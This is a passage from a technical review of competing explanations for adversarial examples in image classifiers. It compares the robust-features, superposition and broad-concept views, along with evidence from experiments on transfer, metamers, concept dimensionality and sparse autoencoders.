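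Sharpness-aware minimisation provides better evidence that there are two separate weaknesses. This training method favours weights that can change slightly without changing the loss much. It reduced the share of target-specific attacks at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent and raised robust accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent. But the average L2 change needed to overwrite the patterns stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

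Crawford and colleagues also used the measure to explain why the robust dataset gives so little protection at 8/255. Only 9.6 per cent of successful attacks on a network trained on that dataset scored below 0.1, so the network was again using fragile patterns. Their explanation is that an adversarially trained network builds its robust features partly out of non-robust ones, so images made to match its robust features still contain non-robust ones.

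### Patterns that only some training methods use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the patterns are generally useful. They made robust and non-robust versions of two image collections and trained networks on them, both with labels and with three methods that don't use labels. These methods were contrastive learning, which gives two altered copies of an image similar representations; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images.

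On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset preserved at least 79 per cent of the usual accuracy under every method, while the non-robust dataset preserved as little as 31 per cent. The contrast was sharper on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, the non-robust dataset preserved 65 per cent with labels, 14 per cent with a diffusion model and 7 per cent with contrastive learning.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one training method, similar to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in training images to trigger a chosen label. The comparison seems too strong, because non-robust features predict the labels of ordinary test images, where nobody planted them. And training without labels wouldn't necessarily preserve a pattern just because it predicts labels. But Li and colleagues also extracted patterns from the networks trained without labels, and those didn't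 carry over to other methods either. This counts against the idea that faint patterns are as much a part of an image's content as ears and tails, since the faint patterns a network uses depend on how it is trained.

Training on the robust dataset did not make models robust in general either. Contrastive learning on it gave a robust accuracy of 0.23 per cent at a perturbation size of 4/255 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

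### Shared patterns or shared geometry

An adversarial attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works on another. Transfer lets people attack a system without access to its weights. It is also the hardest fact to explain for any theory that attributes attacks to the quirks of a single network.

Ilyas and colleagues expect attacks to transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns, so an attack that overwrites one of these patterns fools them all. They used a ResNet-50 to make attacked images with next-class labels, then trained five network designs on them. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of that design. Nakkiran's attacks fit this trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn to classify ordinary images from them. These results support the explanation,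 though a design that resembles ResNet-50 might learn better from the images and be fooled more often for other reasons.

Other researchers attribute transfer to the way networks arrange their features. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that superposition could arguably predict transfer, and Gorton and Lewis answer Ilyas and colleagues directly in their paper's title, which replaces "features" with "superposition". Stevinson and colleagues tested this with their artificial task, in which classes share too few dimensions. They trained networks from different random starting weights under three conditions. In the first, all inputs varied independently. In the second, inputs came in pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring tended to be active together.

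Features that occur together tend to get directions that overlap little. Paired inputs therefore fix the angle within each pair, and the ring fixes the order of all the classes, while independent inputs allow almost any arrangement. The researchers compared networks by listing the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each network and correlating the lists.

| Inputs | Similarity of arrangement between networks | Transfer |
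|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.17 to 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.25 to 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.80 to 0.92 | 98% |

(The ranges cover three sizes of network.)

### What rotation leaves unchanged

Stevinson and colleagues also proved that two networks have the same best attacks if one's representation is a rotated copy of the other's. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If the first network has encoder W_e and class vectors w, the second has QW_e and Qw. Its best attack from class j to class k points along

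(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

which is the first network's best attack. In the earlier three-class example, the class vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A quarter turn changes them to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), but the best attack from class 2 to class 3 still changes the three inputs in the proportions 0.71, −0.29 and 0.29.

The proof is correct, but it only weakly supports the geometric explanation. The encoder and the class vectors rotate together, so the two networks give every input identical scores. Any attack on one would therefore work on the other, with or without superposition.

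*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a wider class of changes. One network has representation h and reads out w · h. The other has representation Q⁻¹h and readout Qᵀw, where Q can now be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches the space. The two networks always give the same output, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly even when the angles don't match. If we double the first coordinate of every encoder direction in the three-class example and halve the first coordinate of every class vector, the angle between the encoder directions for classes 1 and 3 shrinks from 45 to 27 degrees, but no score changes.

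The result is different if the attacker changes the representation directly. The change that most harms the first network points along w. When Q is a random rotation, the harm to the second network, as a share of the harm to the first, is the cosine between w and Qw. These are in effect two random directions, so in high dimensions the harm is usually close to zero, and half the time the change helps the second network.

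Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten ResNet18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They optimised a single change to move 20 images from one class to another, and added it either to the pixels or to an internal layer. Pixel changes worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they were optimised for, or slightly less well. Changes to internal layers worked on the networks they were optimised for but rarely on others, and the occasional exceptions were at the first layer. Optimising against as many as seven networks at once made no apparent difference. The size limits on the changes were well above 8/255, so the transfer of the pixel attacks is weak evidence about barely visible changes.

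This narrows what "shared geometry" can mean. The networks don't share actual directions, so at most they share the relations between directions and the way inputs map to them. This doesn't refute Stevinson and colleagues, whose attacks change inputs.

### Whether the explanations compete

The correlations in the transfer experiment of Stevinson and colleagues changed the data as well as the arrangement, so the experiment supports the geometric explanation less clearly than it seems to. In the ring, if the inputs for class 4 are active, those for class 5 probably are too. A high input for class 4 therefore makes class 5 a more likely answer than a class on the far side of the ring. Each class's inputs have become what Ilyas and colleagues call useful features for its neighbours, and networks that learn this pattern should also share attacks.

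In the independent condition, all the networks were accurate but only 5 per cent of attacks transferred, so sharing a task and data is not enough for transfer. This doesn't decide the matter either, because independent inputs contain no faint patterns to exploit, and Ilyas and colleagues would therefore expect such attacks to behave like Nakkiran's.

Both sides can also explain most results from image networks. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Networks trained by different methods might use different patterns, or arrange the same ones differently. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to changes in similar parts of the input and that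 simple attacks transfer among them, but transfer is weak when one of the two networks is an ordinary one. Adversarial training may leave networks with only a small common set of patterns, or with few ways to arrange them.

These accounts mostly describe different stages of one process. Correlations in the data shape the arrangement of features, and the arrangement determines which small changes fool the network. They disagree on one point, which is what makes a feature robust. Ilyas and colleagues hold that this depends on the data and the allowed perturbation size. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in a network where it interferes with them.

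### An experiment that would separate them

The test is to keep the patterns fixed and change only their arrangement. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, came fairly close to this. They found that the representations of separately trained digit classifiers are nearly linear transformations of each other, however far apart the networks' weights are. They then trained pairs of networks with a penalty on the correlation between their representations. Attacks transferred considerably less between these networks, with little loss of accuracy, although the benefit shrank for larger attacks. But two arrangements of the same features would still be linearly related, so a penalty that removes this relation probably makes the networks use different features. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that it diversifies the non-robust ones.

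A better experiment would start with one trained image network and freeze the layers that extract features from pixels. Researchers would add a narrow final stage, in which the classes have to share dimensions, and train many copies of it with the class vectors fixed in different arrangements. They would compare only copies with similar accuracy and robust accuracy, and check that the copies don't just compute the same scores in different coordinates. If shared patterns explain transfer, attacks should transfer about equally well between any two copies, whereas if shared geometry explains it, transfer should fall as the arrangements diverge. Some transfer would remain either way because the frozen layers have their own geometry, so researchers would look at how transfer differs between pairs.

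Stevinson and colleagues have already trained networks that could be used for a rough version. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow final stage. The classes ended up evenly spaced, in a random order that differed between runs. The networks therefore share a pretrained starting model and training images but differ in which classes are neighbours.

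If transfer depended on the arrangement, the retraining test of Ilyas and colleagues could show whether the non-transferring attacks contain real patterns. Researchers would label each attacked image with the wrong class the attack produced, then train a fresh network on these images. If the network learned to classify ordinary photographs, the attacks would contain real patterns, but geometry would still determine which networks they fool. If it learned nothing, the attacks would be bugs of the kind Nakkiran built, and the link between transfer and real patterns would still hold.

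## The view that learned concepts cover far more inputs than human ones

A network's concept of "cat" includes every input it labels "cat", and most of those inputs may look nothing like cats. Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this breadth, which puts part of every concept close to any photograph. Compression can broaden a concept because the network must give the same label to inputs that differ only in details it discards.

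### Changes a network cannot see

Suppose a network's first layer is a linear map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 outputs. The input can then change in at least 2,560 independent directions without affecting any output. These directions span the map's null space. Later layers receive only the outputs, so they can't detect these changes.

Some widely used networks do have such a layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and applies the same linear map to each one. In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined a model that turns each 32 by 32 colour patch (3,072 values) into 768 numbers, and found a null space of 2,304 dimensions. A 224 by 224 image has 49 patches, so noise of any strength in 112,896 of its 150,528 dimensions leaves the predictions identical. But with 16 by 16 patches, the same type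 of model turns 768 values into 768 numbers, and its null space has only two dimensions.

A model's insensitivity to some input changes can help a defender. Liu and colleagues searched for noise that hardly affected a transformer's output, then trained the model further to ignore that noise, which made the model more robust to attacks.

### Different pictures, identical scores

A classifier's failure to respond to a change in an image is a fault when the change matters to a person. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier from reversible layers, which turn an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The label depends only on 1,000 of these numbers, the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran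 the network backwards to get a picture. The picture looked like the second image, but all 1,000 of its scores matched the first. The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet-18, and a gradient search found similar pairs for ResNet-152, an ordinary network.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it. If ears were enough to identify every cat in the training set, the loss would do little to make the network use whiskers too. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers that the main classifier ignores, while training the main network to make the second classifier fail. This pushes information about the class out of those numbers.

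A single input can show that a network is both too sensitive and too insensitive. Suppose an image looks like a cat but the network labels it "dog". The network was too sensitive to the change if the attacker started from a photograph of a cat, and too insensitive if the attacker started from a photograph of a dog. Jacobsen and colleagues did not limit the size of their changes, so their result shows that the images a network labels "dog" can include pictures of almost anything, but not that small changes to ordinary photographs can produce those pictures.

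*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a search that works for arbitrary pairs of images. It starts from one image and ends at an input that looks almost identical to the other, while the network's confidence in the first image's class hardly changes. Confidence also stays nearly constant along the straight line between the start and end points. An adversarial example may therefore belong to the same connected region as genuine members of the wrong class, instead of lying in an isolated pocket. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that very different images can have nearly the same representation in transformers too.

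### Robustness to changes that matter

Training a network to resist small changes can make it ignore changes that it should notice. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered digits within an L-infinity budget so that people would see a different digit. They made some alterations by hand and others automatically, using the nearest digit of another class as a guide. Forty people then labelled the results. At a budget of 0.4, at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label for 88 per cent of the digits altered by hand, but only 37 per cent of those altered automatically.

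One tested model came with a mathematical proof that no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer on 87 per cent of test digits. The proof is right, but the model agreed with people on only 12 per cent of the handmade digits, because it kept its answer when the digit itself had changed. Among the automatically altered digits that people saw as different, an undefended network agreed with people 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 per cent for five robust models.

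A model can score well on test digits and still be wrong about digits in general because the dataset is narrow. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image predicts fairly well whether the digit is an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect that number. This makes the feature useful and robust on the dataset, although it has little to do with what makes an 8.

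The budget of 0.4 is very large, and the trade-off is severe only when the budget exceeds the distance at which the true class changes. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that people start to see different objects at changes of about 25/255 to 32/255, three to four times the usual budget of 8/255. But on digits, even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

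### What people see in a network's metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks by adjusting white noise until its representation at a chosen layer closely matched that of a natural image. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should still be able to say what the metamer shows.

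Volunteers sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognise those made from early layers, but they did little better than chance on those made from the last layers of all ten standard networks, and many of these images looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result, producing sounds that people couldn't identify as words. Networks trained without labels did too, which suggests that class labels are not the cause.

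Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than required by the task. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, but training on random noise of the same size did not.

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. The correlation was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image network. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily. This makes sense because a concept can include everything very close to a real cat, as robustness requires, and still include things that aren't cats, which can make its metamers unrecognisable.

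People might also have unrecognisable metamers, but nobody can compute them for a brain. Feather and colleagues argue that such metamers are at least avoidable, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) does not settle the question. In its experiments, people agreed with each of four models at close to the chance rate on images designed to target that model. In simulations, a model that correctly predicted people's choices would have reached 86 to 88 per cent agreement.

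### Measuring a concept

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how broad a network's concepts are. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from uniform random noise and take projected gradient steps, with no limit on the total perturbation, until the probability of the class passes 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples per class.

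They then calculate the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If the variances along the samples' main, mutually perpendicular directions are λ_1, λ_2 and so on, the ratio is

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …).

Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 have a participation ratio of 9/3 = 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, and variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 1.04, because nearly all the variation is along one direction. The table compares the results with the participation ratio of natural images of the same kind.

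| Network | Input dimension | Network's concept | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so its set for a given caption contains every image whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the caption's embedding. This threshold is strict, since real photographs reach only about 0.3 with captions such as "an image of a cat". The result was practically the same for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

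A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, also showed a large gap, with at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. The network's figure is a lower bound because the method needs far more than a million samples to estimate such a high dimension.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have learned concepts of lower dimension, and ImageNet networks showed the same trend. This gives the view an advantage over explanations based on input dimension, which is the same for all networks trained on the same images.

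Most samples still looked like noise to people, even for fairly robust networks. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, the concepts' dimension ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and no samples were recognisable. In a network with 71 per cent, a few classes, with dimensions between 80 and 140, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. But a concept with a low dimension can still vary differently from real images. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

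### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model in which the concept is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

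The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so each of these D − d directions contributes 1/6. In the other d directions, the random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

For CIFAR-10, two random images have an average squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512, which corresponds to a distance of 22.6. With radii between 6 and 30, an ellipsoid of low dimension is almost as far away. In simulations, one with all 3,072 dimensions had an average squared distance of only about 50, or a distance of 7. (The formula gives about 11 for the squared distance, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

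The same formula shows that a high dimension isn't enough. With all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of only 1, the distance would be 22.6 − 1 = 21.6. Ignoring some input directions isn't enough on its own either. For the linear map to 512 outputs, all inputs with the same outputs as a given cat image form a flat set of 2,560 dimensions. If that set extends far enough, a random image is √(512/6), or 9.2, away from it. Discarding 2,560 dimensions has reduced the distance from 22.6 to 9.2, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows at most 1.74. To cover the remaining distance, an attacker needs the network to be oversensitive in the directions that do affect its outputs.

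At the other extreme, the formula makes robust networks look much safer than they are. A randomly placed ellipsoid of 250 dimensions would be about 21.7 away, far beyond the budget. Attacks still succeed on many images in networks whose concepts have about that dimension, so the concept's position relative to photographs must matter too.

### What the measurement depends on

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold of these networks has the full dimension of the input. The network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image has a probability of 0.95, every image close enough to it has a probability above 0.9, whichever of the 3,072 directions it differs in. The human concept also has full dimension, since a cat with invisible noise added is still a cat, so strict dimension can't distinguish the two. The participation ratio avoids this problem because directions with tiny variance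 hardly affect it, but it measures how evenly the samples spread across directions rather than the dimension of the set.

The participation ratio also doesn't measure volume. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But shrinking a region by 1 per cent in each of 3,072 directions divides its volume by about 25 trillion and leaves the ratio unchanged. A concept can therefore spread in nearly all directions and still fill a tiny share of input space.

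A more serious difficulty is that the samples started as noise. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the measured participation ratio is too low when there are few samples. By their formula, a million images of untouched noise would measure about 3,063 instead of the true 3,072. The standard network's concepts measured about 3,060, almost the same as untouched noise.

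We should expect this result if the samples barely moved. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 in each direction, or 256 in total. If reaching the concept took a change of length 0.5, the ratio could fall by only about 9, even if all the changes lay along one line. If the search instead started from photographs of dogs and made equally short changes, the samples would vary much as the photographs do, with a ratio of about 10. The ratio for the same concept could therefore be about 3,060 or about 10, depending on where the search began.

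Salvatore and colleagues partly answer this objection. They repeated the search starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise, and the distances to the concept were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise. This supports their claim about distance, which is what matters for attacks, but it doesn't independently measure dimension. The starting point probably matters less for the most robust networks, whose samples had to move much farther. For the lowest-dimensional concepts, the average squared distance was about 600, which is more than the average between two random images.

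An earlier method doesn't rely on the spread of samples. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices of input space through a training image of another class and searched each slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class. In three-dimensional space, a random plane meets a line but a random line almost never does, so the smallest slice that reliably meets a concept indicates the concept's dimension. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, which implies that each concept has more than 3,000 dimensions. The choice of starting images made no difference. This is better evidence that the concepts of standard networks are broad, although the method also gives a higher dimension for concepts closer to the starting image, because a nearby object fills more of the view.

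Fort and colleagues also found that models with higher-dimensional concepts tended to be more accurate and more robust to random noise and image corruption. The later results on attacks showed the opposite trend, with higher-dimensional concepts linked to lower robustness. Both results can be right, because resisting noise and resisting a designed attack are different abilities, but broader concepts are evidently not worse in every way.

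The figures for natural images are also an unfair measure of human concepts, because people can recognise a cat that fills a quarter of a picture when the rest is static. If the cats vary as much per pixel as the static does, adding the static quadruples the total variance but hardly changes the sum of squared variances, because the static's variance is spread over more than 100,000 directions. The participation ratio for a full-size image therefore rises sixteenfold, from 20 to about 320. If the cat fills a sixteenth of the picture, the ratio is about 5,000. These figures are still far below 130,000, but the human concept is clearly much broader than a collection of photographs.

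CLIP's figure has a simpler explanation, which is the null space of its first layer. The version tested has the same patch size and width as the transformer with 112,896 unseen directions, so it has at least that many too. The samples can vary freely in those directions whatever the caption, which helps to explain why gibberish gave the same result as a real description. This part of the dimension comes directly from compression, but it is useless for a small attack.

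### Fitting every photograph

A classifier that must assign every input to one of ten classes, with no "none of these" option, divides all of input space among them. Nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like static, so nearly everything the classifier labels "cat" is static, even if it labels every photograph correctly. The training images contain no static. The classifier must still label it, but nothing in the design requires the high confidence that Salvatore and colleagues found close to random images.

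A learned concept can therefore fit every natural example and still be wrong about most possible inputs, although an attacker has no use for errors on inputs as unlike photographs as static.

The trend across the 18 networks doesn't establish that broad concepts cause vulnerability. Adversarial training directly moves wrong classes away from photographs. If it also moves them away from noise, the samples have farther to travel, and the measured dimension can fall as a side effect. Broad concepts may also have other causes, such as weights that training leaves unconstrained along off-data directions, which could extend a concept far beyond the photographs. A better test would train networks to have narrower concepts without showing them attacked images, and check whether their robust accuracy rises.

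## Does compression cause the attacks seen in trained image networks?

If compression causes adversarial examples, changing how much a network compresses should change how robust it is, even when the photographs stay the same. Researchers could therefore distinguish between the views by training one type of network on one set of photographs while giving its representation more or fewer dimensions, or forcing its feature directions to be at right angles.

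| Proposed cause of vulnerability | More dimensions | Fewer dimensions | Right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional input | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Lack of constraint away from the data | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Features sharing too few dimensions | More robust, unless new features fill the space | Less robust | More robust |
| A few oversensitive directions | More robust only if the layer's response becomes more even | Less robust if the response becomes less even | More robust only if the response becomes more even |
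| Real but faint patterns | Little effect | More robust if the network drops faint patterns | Little effect |
| Concepts that are too broad | More robust if the network keeps more detail | Less robust if it discards more detail | No effect |

Right angles are the most informative change, because only the superposition view predicts that they help on their own.

### A narrow layer before the classifier

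Stevinson and colleagues came closest to running this experiment. They trained vision transformers from scratch, with a narrow linear layer between each network's 384-dimensional output and its class scores. On CIFAR-10, the narrow layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it had 20 to 100.

They then checked whether attacks had the shape that overlapping class vectors would produce. For an attack δ that moves an image from class s to class t, they calculated two numbers for every class c:

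latent profile: w_c · (w_t − w_s)

input profile: g_c · δ

Here g_c is the gradient of class c's score with respect to the pixels. The latent profile depends only on the class vectors and predicts how the score of c would change if the attack moved the representation along the line from w_s to w_t. The input profile estimates how much the actual pixel change shifts that score. The correlation between the profiles excludes classes s and t, because any successful attack raises the score of t relative to that of s.

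In one example, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse, as expected from the class vectors. With an attack budget of 2/255, the average correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten on CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 on CIFAR-100. The trend was the same for two other image collections and two larger budgets.

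Poor accuracy does not explain the pattern, although the narrowest transformers were much less accurate than the widest. In ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.80 as the layer narrowed from ten dimensions to two, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.2 to 94.5 per cent.

Some of the correlation follows from how the test works. The class scores are linear in the narrow layer, so the input profile is approximately w_c · u, where u is the change in the narrow layer's representation. The correlation therefore measures how closely u lines up with w_t − w_s. In two dimensions, the possible directions for u are limited. If the class vectors were spread evenly around a circle and u were a random direction that favoured t over s, the correlation would still average roughly 0.6. The measured 0.89 is higher, but 0.6 is a fairer baseline than zero.

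With ten dimensions, by contrast, the class vectors had an average absolute cosine of 0.12, close to the 1/9 (0.11) that ten vectors have when they are as far apart as possible. In that arrangement, every other class has the same cosine with s as with t, so its latent profile is zero and the input profile has nothing to match. The fall from 0.89 to 0.16 therefore shows that attacks stop disturbing unrelated classes predictably once the class vectors have room to spread out, not that attacks become harder.

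### Robust accuracy with more and fewer dimensions

An appendix to the same paper gives the CIFAR-10 transformers' robust accuracy at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, and their accuracy on images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog.

| Dimensions | Average overlap of class vectors | Correlation of profiles | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy |
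|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

With ten dimensions instead of two, nearly all the avoidable overlap between class vectors disappeared, and robust accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher. But of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from 20.0 per cent to 15.5 per cent. In the artificial task, by contrast, giving each class its own dimension eliminated adversarial examples.

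Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to answer a different objection, that narrow networks are fragile only because they have less capacity. They argue that robust accuracy would then fall along with accuracy on corrupted images, but it stays flat. Shi and colleagues also think the two trends help separate adversarial vulnerability from a general loss of predictive ability. But if flat robust accuracy rules out capacity as the main cause in these networks, it also rules out overlap between crowded class vectors.

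The superposition view can still be defended. A network that gets only 57.6 per cent of images right probably gets the easiest ones right, and those may be harder to attack. The ResNet-50 networks would allow a fairer comparison because their ordinary accuracy hardly varied, but the paper doesn't give their robust accuracy. The narrow layer also affects only the class vectors, so features in earlier layers may overlap as much as before. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the image. If another weakness already lets attacks succeed at 2/255, removing the overlap between classes would make little difference.

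### Weight decay with no narrow layer

Ordinary training can also reduce the number of dimensions a network uses. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 without the narrow layer and increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. They measured effective dimension as the number of principal components (the directions in which the representation varies most) needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance.

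| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation of profiles | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlation rose most sharply between ten and nine effective dimensions. Ten class vectors need nine dimensions to be equally far apart, so they should start to get crowded at about this point. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that standard regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities. But they report only the shape of the attacks on these networks, not how often the attacks succeeded. In the networks with a narrow layer, the shape could change a great deal while robust accuracy stayed almost the same.

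This result is compatible with the subspace theorem of Melamed and colleagues, in which weight decay protects a network by shrinking weights that training would otherwise leave at their random initial values. The same penalty can remove sensitivity to off-data directions in the early layers while crowding the class vectors in the last one. Which effect is larger probably depends on how strong the penalty is, and finding out would require measuring robust accuracy across a range of strengths.

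Leftover initial weights are unlikely to be the main reason the transformers with a narrow layer are vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues trained these networks for up to 300 passes through the data, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a step size that peaked at 0.001. Over a full run, that much decay would shrink an otherwise untouched weight to about 0.5 per cent of its initial size, yet robust accuracy was still below 14 per cent at a small attack budget. The networks could still have off-data weights from another source. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but they were trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately and can therefore add off-data components during training.

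### Active features in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in the hidden layers, where nobody knows the true features. They used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, some of them adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 or 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's representations, with a limit of 8, 16 or 32 active directions at a time. At every limit, the autoencoders reconstructed the representations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis had standardised the representations first, so differences in scale don't explain this result.

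They also counted how many autoencoder features were active for ordinary and attacked images, using 100,000 images of each kind.

| Part of the network | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

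An attack that works by adding up many small false signals should switch on many features, and projected gradient descent nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage. Gorton and Lewis think repeated steps let an attack exploit interference that has accumulated through the layers.

The one-step attack left the last stage almost unchanged, which is a problem for this interpretation. One-step attacks usually fool standard networks on many images, so an attack may not need a large rise in active features to succeed. Projected gradient descent also keeps raising the loss after the network's answer changes, which could move the representation far beyond the decision boundary. A stronger or less familiar representation would push more autoencoder features past their thresholds even without interference. Counting active features when the answer first changes would help separate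 these possibilities.

An autoencoder trained on ordinary images might not be able to represent attacked ones. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a 12-layer version of CLIP by replacing the representation at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. They used images that the model had classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. With the replacement at layer 2, 5 or 8, the model still classified 99 per cent of the original images correctly but only 1 or 2 per cent of the attacked ones, so the reconstruction preserved most of what made the attack work. At layer 11, accuracy was 86 per cent on the originals and 11 per cent on the attacked images.

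Autoencoders seem to disrupt attacks more in language models. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that inserting one makes attacks built on the original model less successful, particularly if the autoencoder is very sparse or sits in an early layer. This might be a useful defence, but it is weak evidence about superposition, because the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly and so changes the network the attack was designed for.

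### What an autoencoder's error measures

Gorton and Lewis argue that reconstruction error is a reasonable proxy for superposition. In their view, a network with more superposition has more features for the autoencoder to learn, more of them are active on each image, and their overlap makes it harder to tell which ones are present. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of anything else that adversarial training might change to reduce the error.

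One candidate is the number of features active at once. Suppose two networks each represent 512 features at right angles in 512 dimensions, so neither has superposition. Each image activates eight equally strong features in the first network and 16 in the second. An autoencoder limited to eight directions per image can reconstruct the first network's representations perfectly but misses half of the squared length of the second's. Its error therefore differs between the networks even though features don't interfere in either.

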